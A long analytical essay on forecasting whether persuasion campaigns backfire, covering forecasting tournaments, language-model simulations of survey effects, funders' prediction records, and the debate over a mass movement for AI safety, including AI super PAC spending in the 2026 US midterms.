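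Researchers could have turned both opinions into forecasts by asking the scholars and the public to predict an experiment's results before it ran. In Vandeweerdt's trial with real British news coverage, support for environmental policies rose slightly, if at all, and fewer readers saw themselves as environmentalists. People who expected the coverage to reduce support for the policies would have been wrong, as would those who expected it not to harm the movement's image.

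### Tournaments and prediction markets

In a forecasting tournament, many people estimate the probabilities of the same events, and the organisers score their forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the method famous by showing that some people forecast political events consistently better than others. Waging Nonviolence (2016), a news site about protest movements, suggested that campaigners could choose their targets better with good forecasts of events such as ceasefires and coups.

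Searches of the web, a large preprint server and PubMed found no forecasting tournament, prediction market (where traders bet on outcomes) or panel of trained forecasters that had posed and resolved a question about whether a campaign would backfire. The searches were for studies of forecasting accuracy and did not cover the question archives of the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold or the forecasting company Good Judgment, so such a question may exist there. People have used prediction markets to forecast whether scientific findings would hold up when somebody repeated the experiment. According to Evans and colleagues, market prices had a correlation of 0.54 with the results, compared with 0.47 for simple surveys of forecasters.

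One reason for the gap is that questions about backfire are hard to resolve. Tournament organisers can ask whether a ballot measure will pass, because officials announce the result, but they can't easily ask whether it would have done better without the campaign, because nobody observes that outcome. They could ask about the result of a trial that compares places with and without the campaign, but few sponsors run such trials.

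A prediction market can come closer to forecasting a campaign's effect by taking two sets of bets, one on support if the campaign goes ahead and one on support if it is cancelled, and refunding the set whose condition isn't met. The difference between the two prices can still be a misleading estimate of the effect. Sponsors often campaign when their cause is already in trouble, so traders may expect low support if a campaign goes ahead, even if they think it will help. The difference would be a fair estimate only if the launch depended on something unrelated to the cause, such as a coin toss.

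Forecasts can also change what they predict. Waging Nonviolence noted that a campaign might alter the event activists were forecasting, then set the problem aside. Similarly, if a warning leads a sponsor to cancel a campaign, nobody will find out whether the warning was right. Only ignored warnings are tested, and sponsors probably ignore the less convincing ones more often.

Finally, backfires are rare, so a good forecaster takes a long time to stand out. Tournaments often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. If 5% of campaigns backfire, a forecaster who answers 5% every time scores 0.0475. One who used the invented warning sign from the previous section would answer 12% for campaigns with the sign and 1.5% for the rest, and would score about 0.045. A tournament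 would need roughly 950 resolved campaigns to have an 80% chance of showing that this small improvement was more than luck. Tournaments on the size of each campaign's effect would need fewer campaigns, because even those that did no harm would provide information.

### Predictions by language models

Researchers can forecast persuasion more cheaply with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They describe an imaginary person to the model, show it a message and ask how that person would answer a survey. They repeat this for many imaginary people, with and without the message, and the difference between the two average answers is the predicted effect.

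A study in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4's predictions of the effects in 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. As the economist Steve Bickley describes it, the predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but were about twice as large. Combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. The correlation stayed high for experiments whose results appeared after the model's training data ended, so the model was not simply reproducing published results.

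That is much better than the political professionals did, but the two tasks were different. The 70 experiments covered many subjects and some had much larger effects than others, so they are easier to rank than messages that all argue for the same policy. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses proposals to use language models only to rank messages, because the models exaggerate effects, and warns that such rankings are coarser than they look.

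Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, re-examined 70 experiments to find out how much it proves when a model's predictions match human results. Researchers may count a predicted effect as a match if it is statistically equivalent to the human one within some margin, such as 0.2 standard deviations. Since most persuasion effects are small, a forecaster who always predicts zero will match many of them. Shao and colleagues found that a constant forecast of zero would also have achieved 72% of GPT-4's matches at that margin. GPT-4 also matched 16 effects that the zero forecast missed, whereas a model that did not respond to the messages would be expected to match fewer than two of these. So GPT-4 had real skill, but less than its number of matches suggested.

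Li and Ji (2026) had less encouraging results in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They tested three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) on an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate messages or none. The models simulated individual answers about as accurately as simple statistical regressions. But their estimates of the messages' effects were wrong by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. Giving the models examples of similar people's answers made the simulated answers more realistic but usually made the estimated effects less accurate. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on behaviour rose from 8 points to 44.

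These are weak models by the standards of late 2026, and the newest ones may do much better. However, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* also judges the method unreliable, though simulated answers sometimes resemble human ones.

There is less evidence on negative effects. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Bickley takes the result as a warning that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages might still help somebody choose the most damaging ones from an existing set. Li and Ji reversed the arguments in three of the climate messages. The predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on behaviour showed no consistent pattern.

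It is easier to recognise that a hostile message will do damage than that a friendly one will. Sponsors need to know whether a model can pick out the few messages that hurt the cause they were written to help, and nobody seems to have published a test of that. Li and Ji's results suggest where a model might fail. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was only 0.11 among real people, but 0.39 among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, and one way of prompting raised it to 0.75. The flu correction that Nyhan and Reifler tested made worried people less likely to believe a myth but also less willing to get the vaccine. A model that links belief too closely to behaviour would probably have predicted that the correction would help.

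## Have funders stopped harmful campaigns before launch?

There are few public records of funders stopping or changing a campaign because they expected it to harm its cause. Foundations, companies and rich individuals pay for many campaigns, and a forecast of harm is most useful to them because they can still refuse an application, ask for changes or stop paying. But funders seldom publish the applications they turn down, partly because doing so would embarrass the applicants, and when a refusal prevents harm, there is no harm to report. The lack of published cases therefore doesn't show that funders never do this.

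The American drug policy office came close in 2002, when it began requiring tests of every television advertisement before national broadcast. But the tests could only stop individual advertisements, and the campaign itself continued.

Some of Just Stop Oil's backers changed their minds, but only after the group had been protesting for more than a year. Trevor Neilson, a co-founder of the Climate Emergency Fund who was no longer involved in it, said in 2023 that the group's protests had become counterproductive. That October Dale Vince, a British green-energy businessman, stopped funding the group and said that electing a Labour government was now the better way to prevent new drilling. The group continued without his money for another 17 months.

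The Climate Emergency Fund kept funding disruptive groups. Its 2026 literature review included the survey around the M25 blockade as evidence, but the fund overstates the survey's results. The review came out a year after Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests, too late to inform any decision about funding those protests.

### Why one refusal may not be enough

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In 2018 its careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, published an article on how people trying to do good can make things worse. They may damage a young field's reputation, draw money and attention away from better work, or commit a field to a poor approach too early. The article advises people to consult more experienced people before acting, especially in small, new fields.

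This advice matters because a campaign usually needs only one willing funder. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Suppose ten funders independently consider a campaign that would do harm, and each has an 80% chance of recognising this. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the campaign has about an 89% chance of being funded. Even if each funder were right 95% of the time, that chance would be about 40%.

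Real funders talk to each other, so their judgements are not independent. In the first example, if all ten always reached the same verdict, the campaign's chance of being funded would fall to 20%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should sometimes defer to the group. Deferring would stop more harmful campaigns, but also good ones that most funders misjudge.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

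Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has recorded many of its forecasts and published how they turned out. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, explained that its decisions depended on subjective judgements, including what would happen with and without a grant. For a campaign, these are estimates of Y₁ and Y₀.

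*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy records predictions about its grants. Staff who recommend a grant write an internal case for it, which can include predictions, each with a probability, an outcome and a date. If Open Philanthropy approves the grant, the predictions go into a database, and staff later mark them true or false, often when the grant comes up for renewal.

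By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 ready to score, they had marked 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The probabilities were mostly well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance, for example, happened about 30% of the time. The exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them.

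Staff were much worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. They scored 0.037 on a measure of this ability that runs from 0 to 0.25. Prieto notes that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and is unsure whether spending more time would be worth it.

None of Prieto's seven example predictions is about harm to a cause. They include whether a grantee would hire analysts, whether companies would promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Staff filling in the form are told to look through their write-up for "expectations or worries" they could turn into predictions, so some of the other 2,843 predictions may have been about harm. But even if one prediction in 100 was about harm, only about seven of those scored so far would be. If 5% of the predictions about harm came true, the expected number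 of harmful outcomes would be less than one, too few to show whether staff can recognise a harmful campaign.

The system has two weaknesses for this purpose. The person who made a prediction usually also scores it, so the person who recommended a grant would have to record any damage the grant did to the cause. The database also includes only approved grants, so it would leave out forecasts about a campaign that staff rejected as too risky.

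Coefficient Giving still uses forecasting internally, although it now keeps the page of its Forecasting Fund only as a record of the fund's work.

### The Heartland Institute's billboard

The Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank that disputes that people are the main cause of climate change, lost donors in May 2012 because of a single digital billboard in the suburb of Maywood. It showed Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and injured 23, beside the words "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" According to the Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber billboard continues to hurt Heartland Institute* (2012), Heartland planned to follow it with billboards of Osama bin Laden, Charles Manson and Fidel Castro. Heartland took the billboard down after 24 hours and dropped the rest of the series.

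Heartland had expected trouble and called the risk a "necessary price" for reaching people who were not following the debate, in a statement quoted in the National Wildlife Federation's *Heartland suggests and quickly retracts that believing in climate change puts you* (2012). Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that Heartland had expected the left to "raise a stink" but was surprised that its own friends were so put off. Two speakers withdrew from its climate conference that month. One, the economist Ross McKitrick, wrote that Heartland could not promote a debate while equating the other side with terrorists.

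State Farm, an insurer and one of Heartland's largest donors, said it was ending its support because of the billboard. The drinks company Diageo, the military insurer USAA and a Bermudan insurers' association that had given $125,000 over two years also withdrew. The insurers had mostly funded a separate Heartland unit that opposed subsidised building on coasts and flood plains, which environmentalists also opposed. Heartland soon had to spin the unit off.

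Mother Jones' *Heartland Institute Adviser* (2012) puts the lost funding at about $825,000, an estimate by a group campaigning against Heartland. Some of that loss came before the billboard, when companies left after Heartland's confidential donor list became public. The scientist Peter Gleick had obtained the list by deception in February. *Bast responds to Laden et al's criticism of The Heartland Institute* (2013), a critical post on the blog Scholars and Rogues, counted 21 of 46 major corporate donors lost during the year, along with $1.315 million in expected donations.

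Yet Heartland's total income rose. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Heartland Institute*, show revenue of $4.57 million in 2011, $5.33 million in 2012, $4.78 million in 2013 and $6.74 million in 2014. The 2012 increase was almost 17%, slightly more than the 15% rise in receipts that Joseph Bast, Heartland's president, had claimed. The blog had suspected that his claim relied on a trick of wording.

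Heartland might have raised more without the billboard, but its 2012 target of $7.7 million is a poor estimate of what it would have raised, especially because the target was set before the February leak. The figure comes from Heartland's leaked plan, according to DeSmog's *Corporate Exodus From Heartland Institute Continues As USAA and Insurers Bail*. Goldenberg (2012) reported in *Heartland Institute In Financial Crisis After Billboard Controversy* that Bast admitted the advertisement had been costly, but also blamed his own weakness in financial management.

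All of this concerns harm to the sponsor rather than to its cause. Heartland called the billboard an "experiment", but there is no published measurement of its effect on opinion, and one sign in one suburb for a day is unlikely to have directly changed many minds. The donors probably prevented more harm to Heartland's cause than they did to it, since its supporters' reaction ended the series. They acted only after the first billboard, and Heartland's surprise suggests that it hadn't asked them beforehand.

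### America's failed climate bill

Foundations put far more money into the campaign for a cap-and-trade law in the United States, which would limit total emissions and let companies buy and sell permits to emit within that limit. In 2007 large companies and environmental organisations formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to press for such a law. The House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but in July 2010 the Senate's leader gave up on finding the 60 votes it needed. Republicans won the House that November.

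The Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned a retrospective on the failed campaign for cap and trade from the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol, and its director joined the panel that discussed it, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013). Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013) argues that the campaign "did much to provoke and mobilize fierce enemies" and left them stronger for later fights. In its account, USCAP bargained with companies and politicians in Washington and treated the public as an audience for advertisements. Meanwhile the Tea Party, a conservative movement with about 900 local groups, punished Republicans who compromised. Mike Castle, a Republican congressman who had supported cap and trade, lost his party's nomination for a Senate seat.

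Skocpol also thinks the danger was visible beforehand. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores the votes of members of Congress each year, and its scores already showed few moderate Republicans willing to lead a compromise. John McCain, the Republican whom campaigners most hoped to win over, had stopped sponsoring climate bills while running for president in 2007 and 2008.

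This evidence is more useful for predicting failure than backfire. If Republicans were already becoming more opposed to climate policy before 2009, their opposition would probably have grown without the bill. Skocpol dates the Tea Party's start to a television commentator's attack on help for struggling mortgage holders in February 2009, and health reform angered the same activists. She also attributes the Democrats' losses in 2010 partly to a weak economy and low turnout among young and minority voters. The campaign may have given the Tea Party another target, but its own effect is unknown.

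In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of USCAP, accused Skocpol of hindsight bias. He wrote that USCAP was meant to be one part of a wider coalition that never came together, and he blamed execution rather than strategy. But he agreed that campaigners had no plan for the Tea Party. The journalist David Roberts added, in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, that many others had also failed to see it coming.

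The climate blogger Joe Romm, also in Grist, put most of the blame on opponents and the press. He thought the biggest avoidable mistake was not using a budget procedure called reconciliation, which would have let the bill pass the Senate with 51 votes. Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out using it for climate legislation. She warned that treating the defeat as a near miss would lead campaigners to repeat it. Congress passed a major climate law through reconciliation in 2022 with no Republican votes, but that law relied on subsidies instead of a cap. Republicans cut back much of it in 2025.

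A funder could find support in this debate for almost any conclusion. Skocpol describes two other retrospectives aimed at funders, each of which recommended moving money towards the kinds of groups it favoured. Even a clear warning might not have stopped the campaign. Larry Schweiger, the head of the National Wildlife Federation, told the panel that he had known in 2010 that the time was not right, but had thought the climate problem was too urgent to wait.

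### What a checkable record would contain

Skocpol relied heavily on *The Climate War*, a book Pooley wrote as a journalist, because he interviewed campaigners before they knew the outcome. A funder can create similar evidence by recording its own expectations, but they have to be precise. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that many old long-range forecasts were too vague to score.

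Open Philanthropy's form already contains part of what a funder would need to check forecasts of harm.

| Element | Open Philanthropy's form | What a forecast of harm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A probability and an outcome | The probability that the cause ends up worse off |
| Measure | Whatever outcome the staff member chooses | A named poll, vote or count of behaviour |
| Date | Yes | Yes, late enough for opponents to respond |
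| Comparison | Not requested | Similar people or places without the campaign |
| Scorer | Usually the person who made the prediction | Someone with no stake in the grant |

Suppose a foundation is considering advertisements for a wind-power law and can run them in ten of 20 similar towns. Before launch, a staff member writes, "There is a 10% chance that on 1 June 2028 support for the law will be at least two points lower in the ten towns with advertisements than in the other ten." The forecast includes everything in the table except an independent scorer. But if the foundation polls 1,500 people in each group of towns, sampling error would produce a gap that large about 14% of the time even if the advertisements had no effect. With 10,000 people in each group, it would do so about 0.2% of the time.

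The foundation would also need to check that its forecasts of harm score better than simply predicting the base rate, or a rough guess at it, because otherwise they aren't useful. If backfires are rare, someone with no skill will score far better than Open Philanthropy's 0.217 by giving every campaign the same low chance of backfiring.

A national campaign such as USCAP's leaves no towns outside it to use for comparison. Its funders could still have written down in January 2009 how many Republican senators they expected to vote for the bill, and how far that number would have to fall before they stopped paying. This would have made the collapse of Republican support harder to explain away while some of the money was still unspent, though it would not have shown whether the campaign backfired.

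Funders could keep the same record for campaigns they refuse. If another funder pays for one of them, the funder that refused it can check whether its fear was justified, though here too the least convincing fears would be tested most often.

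## What do the present forecasts about AI campaigns rest on?

Some campaigners want governments to limit or halt development of the most capable AI systems, which they fear could escape human control and even kill everyone. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on that risk, calls for a worldwide pause. Its biggest march drew about 300 people, but writers who share its worries already disagree about whether a mass movement would help or harm the cause. Their predictions rest mainly on comparisons with past campaigns, because the best-known experiments on AI messages tested which messages work and could not detect harm.

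### The case against a mass movement

In September 2025, the researcher Anton Leicht predicted in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement was "quite likely to do more harm than good", judged by the campaigners' own aim of reducing the danger from AI.

Leicht argues that a movement holds together by committing to a simple demand, but that the policies that would make AI safer change with the technology. A movement founded to stop development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could tell from the number of deaths whether they were succeeding. Nobody can observe the risk of extinction rising or falling, so supporters may see a change of demand as a betrayal. Leicht expects people who joined out of worry about jobs, inequality or the power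 of technology companies to take over the movement.

The movement could also undermine existing support. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If wealthy donors had been building a movement at the time, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition as bought.

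Finally, Leicht fears that radical groups will damage the reputation of moderate ones. He accepts that radicals can also help moderates (the radical flank effect), but only when people can tell the two groups apart. AI safety groups often share funders, which makes them easy to confuse. He would prefer narrowly focused organisations such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

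The Senate vote is Leicht's best evidence, but it doesn't show a campaign harming its own cause. PauseAI joined the opposition to the moratorium, and the Senate still rejected it. Leicht replies that the group's contribution was tiny compared with that of the populist right, led by Steve Bannon.

His main historical example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people behind one fixed demand. He argues that they could not have moved together to another issue, and cites the UK Independence Party's weak results after the referendum. Yet Nigel Farage, the party's former leader, led Reform UK to 14% of the vote in the 2024 general election, campaigning largely on immigration. The other comparison is with disruptive climate protest, which may have hurt the movement's image but has not been shown to reduce support for its demands.

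*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an online essay from early 2025, makes a narrower prediction. It favours appeals to the general public but warns that PauseAI's protests "risk being massively net negative" because they come too early. It argues that most people have no opinion on the subject yet, and that their first impression of it would be a handful of protesters who look like cranks. In the comments, a defender of the protests called this prediction baseless and argued that large protests grow out of small ones. Another commenter, who had helped with protests against an American internet bill and a German railway station, recalled that those were large almost from the start. Neither side offered measurements to support its view.

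### The case for one

Supporters of a mass movement for AI safety start by arguing that insider advocacy is weak. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how AI safety advocates have mostly worked as insiders, in government, think tanks and the AI companies themselves. They won an executive order from President Biden and safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act, but President Trump rescinded the order and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its law. Politicians risk little by dropping such measures if voters won't punish them for it.

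*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, extends the argument to lobbying. Companies have the advantage while a policy is technical and obscure, because lobbyists and donations work best when voters aren't watching. Once an issue starts to decide elections, money has less influence. On this view, if campaigners stayed out of politics, AI would still become a political issue, and the industry would be left to define it.

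*One year of PauseAI UK* claims that organising large numbers of people to demand a pause will "robustly help make the future go better". This prediction seems to allow little chance that such a campaign will backfire.

The supporters' favourite model is the climate movement. Social Change Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), credits it with turning scattered concerns into a global call for action, which AI's critics have not done. Cathy Rogers, a researcher who works with the lab, told Transformer that the climate movement benefited from varied tactics because its members agreed on one goal. She also cited Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but, according to the lab, drew attention to home insulation and helped moderate groups win policy changes. The roadblocks also prompted ministers to seek tougher protest laws.

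Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the comparison with the British campaign against slavery, which quickly changed public opinion even though slavery was embedded in the economy. Transformer points out that banning the slave trade took 20 years and ending slavery itself took another 30, which is too slow for people who expect dangerous AI soon.

These examples have the same fault as lists of famous failures, because the supporters chose movements known for their success. The climate movement also serves as an example on both sides of the argument. Felix de Simone of PauseAI's American branch said that climate change had become politically polarised in the United States and that his movement must avoid this "at all costs".

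Insiders may also achieve more than the supporters acknowledge. According to the 2026 essay, a three-person team at ControlAI, another group worried about extinction, persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

### Two tests of messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about extinction came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

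The survey had no control group, so it could only rank messages against each other and could not detect harm. Respondents had to reject one message in every question, so some message had to come last. If all 18 messages had made people more willing to act, by between one and five percentage points, the one-point message would still have ranked last.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer a reason to expect harm. They cite research suggesting that people who are reminded of death defend their existing beliefs and may reject whatever reminded them. They did not test this in their survey, because they didn't ask whether respondents' support for regulation had changed.

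Social Change Lab's trial, in March 2026, came closer to testing effects. The essay reports that 3,467 British adults read about one or more possible harms from AI, assigned at random, and that the lab then measured their willingness to act. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The trial measured behaviour as well as stated intentions, and more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

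A low score on that index is not evidence of a boomerang effect, because the essay does not give the share who signed among people who had read nothing about AI. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the extinction text lowered willingness to act or raised it a little. The lab's funding appeal for this research, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, listed eight groups in each country and outcomes such as signing a petition or joining a campaign, but did not mention a control group. The lab also has a stake in the subject, since it advises campaigners and has received money from the Climate Emergency Fund.

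A weak message can waste an opportunity without harming the campaign's cause. If PauseAI spends its money on messages about extinction when messages about jobs would have recruited more people, it misses out on those recruits, but its cause is no worse off than if it had stayed silent.

The best available evidence on a negative effect comes from experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to the 2026 essay's summary, reading about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. This counts against the common fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. The experiments do not show how people react to a protest, or to a campaign that opponents are attacking.

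A fall in concern about losing control of AI could be a sign that campaigns are doing harm, but reports conflict on whether concern has fallen. The essay cites a Seismic Foundation survey as showing a fall from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more publicity about extinction. A paper by Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the foundation, says that such concern has held steady at around 60%. The two figures probably come from different questions. Even if concern did fall, that would not show that the publicity caused the fall.

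### What the public wants

Support for regulating AI is broad. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The essay also reports that 89% of Britons want an independent regulator with enforcement powers. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, found that a large majority favoured more active regulation.

The support is also shallow. In a 2025 survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

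A campaign for AI regulation starts with most of the public on its side, so it could lose many supporters but cannot gain many more. The nuclear industry in Nevada was in the opposite position, with little support to lose. The AI campaign's best hope is to make existing supporters care more, which a poll that only measures support would not detect.

### The industry's money in the 2026 midterms

The opposition is already organised. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for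 their midterm millions*, describes its aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has large backing from the AI company Anthropic.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, when there was no mass movement for it to fight, which suggests that it was a reaction to bills and lobbying. A larger movement might attract more money against it, but staying small did not prevent opponents from organising.

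*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future, an industry group, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told the Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

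The general election in November went badly for the AI industry. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum in a competitive race, to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats win Congress.

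The network had already become cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described AI super PACs changing tactics in response to hostility from both parties. By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to the Intercept's figures, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

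In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* goes further, but a campaign can lose without having backfired. Democrats did well across the country, and Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million. If every losing campaign counted as a backfire, Public First's campaign for Bores would be one too.

Election totals are a poor measure of influence in other ways. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI committees had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Crypto groups supplied about $170 million of the $250 million, so that record is mostly theirs. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how safe seats inflate a committee's success rate. The main crypto network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.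 White thinks such committees get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of them. If so, the best measure of Leading the Future's effect would be the number of state bills that lawmakers were afraid to introduce, which election results don't show.

### The movement that did appear

Opposition to data centres has grown much faster than PauseAI. By the essay's count, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres in 2026. These groups mostly object to water use, electricity bills and noise. In Pennsylvania, a petition with just over 1,800 signatures stopped one project.

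PauseAI has also moved closer to other causes. PauseAI (2026) describes its London march that February as a joint event with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, and the two groups were represented in equal numbers.

Leicht might take both developments as support for his prediction that other grievances would crowd out safety. But nobody in AI safety built the data centre groups, so they can't be safety groups that other grievances took over. It is also unclear whether they help the cause, because a company that loses a site in Pennsylvania may build elsewhere.

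### The threat against OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that the authorities and its security staff attributed to an activist. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, which opposes the development of superintelligent AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both publicly condemned violence, and PauseAI already barred its members from any illegal activity.

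This was an early chance to observe the guilt by association that Leicht had predicted two months before. No damage was obvious by the following June, when the two leading candidates in the New York primary both campaigned on AI safety. That is weak evidence, because one Democratic district in Manhattan is not typical. A pollster could have asked the same question about AI regulation just before and just after the lockdown, as Social Change Lab did around the M25 blockade, but only if a survey had already been under way.

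Rogers warned, in line with the climate research, that violence can tarnish a whole movement. Threats are therefore a greater risk to the cause than hunger strikes, such as those a few activists held outside AI companies in 2025.

### The signs so far

The seven early signs from the fifteen earlier cases can be applied to campaigns to limit advanced AI as they stood in December 2026.

| Sign | Present? | Observable now? |
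|---|---|---|
| Low trust in the sponsor | Unclear for PauseAI; AI companies, one of which backs Public First, are widely distrusted | Yes, with a survey |
| A hidden plan that could leak | Unknown | Only by insiders |
| Costs falling on an identifiable group | Yes, on AI companies and their investors | Yes |
| An organised opponent ready to act | Yes, Leading the Future | Yes |
| An issue already tied to party | Partly; the Senate vote was almost unanimous, but Democrats gained from anger about data centres | Yes, with polls broken down by party |
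| A test in which some people or messages went the wrong way | Not shown | Yes, with a control group |
| Coverage about the campaigners and not the demand | Possibly, after the lockdown | Yes, by coding news articles |

Two signs are clearly present. The earlier cases averaged just over three, whether or not they harmed their cause, so the count is almost no help in predicting the outcome. The opponents also show some of the signs. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

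The risk that AI regulation becomes a partisan issue deserves the closest attention, because both camps fear it. If support for regulation fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats, national support could stay at 80% while a law became harder to pass.

### Predictions that could be scored

PauseAI UK has made one checkable prediction. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that the group's protests double in size every seven months and describes an imagined march of a million people in Westminster. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, that rate implies about 1,200 by the end of April 2027 and a million in December 2032. A reader pointed out that some forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human experts by early 2029, when the march would have only about 10,600 people. Growth elsewhere has been slower. As of early 2025, the San Francisco protests were still drawing 25 to 40 people.

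That prediction is about the size of the movement, which could grow and still harm its cause. The other claims need a measure, a date and a comparison. The thresholds below are only suggestions.

| Claim | Measure | Date | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicals discredit moderates (Leicht) | Support for compulsory safety tests of AI among people shown a report on the lockdown, compared with people shown unrelated news | 30 June 2027 | Support is less than 3 points lower |
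| Other causes take over (Leicht) | Share of marchers at PauseAI UK's largest event who give the risks of advanced AI as their main reason | 31 December 2027 | The share is at least half |
| Organised voters move politicians (PauseAI) | Members of Parliament who publicly back limits on advanced AI, in constituencies with and without a local campaign | 31 December 2027 | The campaign adds no supporters |

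The first test would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point drop from 80% support. A polling company could run it within weeks. But it would measure only ordinary voters' immediate reactions, and Leicht is at least as worried about officials, who are harder to survey.

Both camps could bet on the result of the third test. PauseAI could choose 200 constituencies whose members had not yet taken a position, pick half at random and organise volunteers there to write letters and hold meetings. If 10% of members would come out in favour anyway and the campaign raised this to 25%, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the campaign backfired, fewer members would come out in favour in those constituencies than in the other half. Like other local trials, this one would not measure the effect of national news, such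 as another threat or scandal. PauseAI would also have to leave 100 constituencies alone until the end of 2027, which the group's own members may refuse to do if they think there is little time left.
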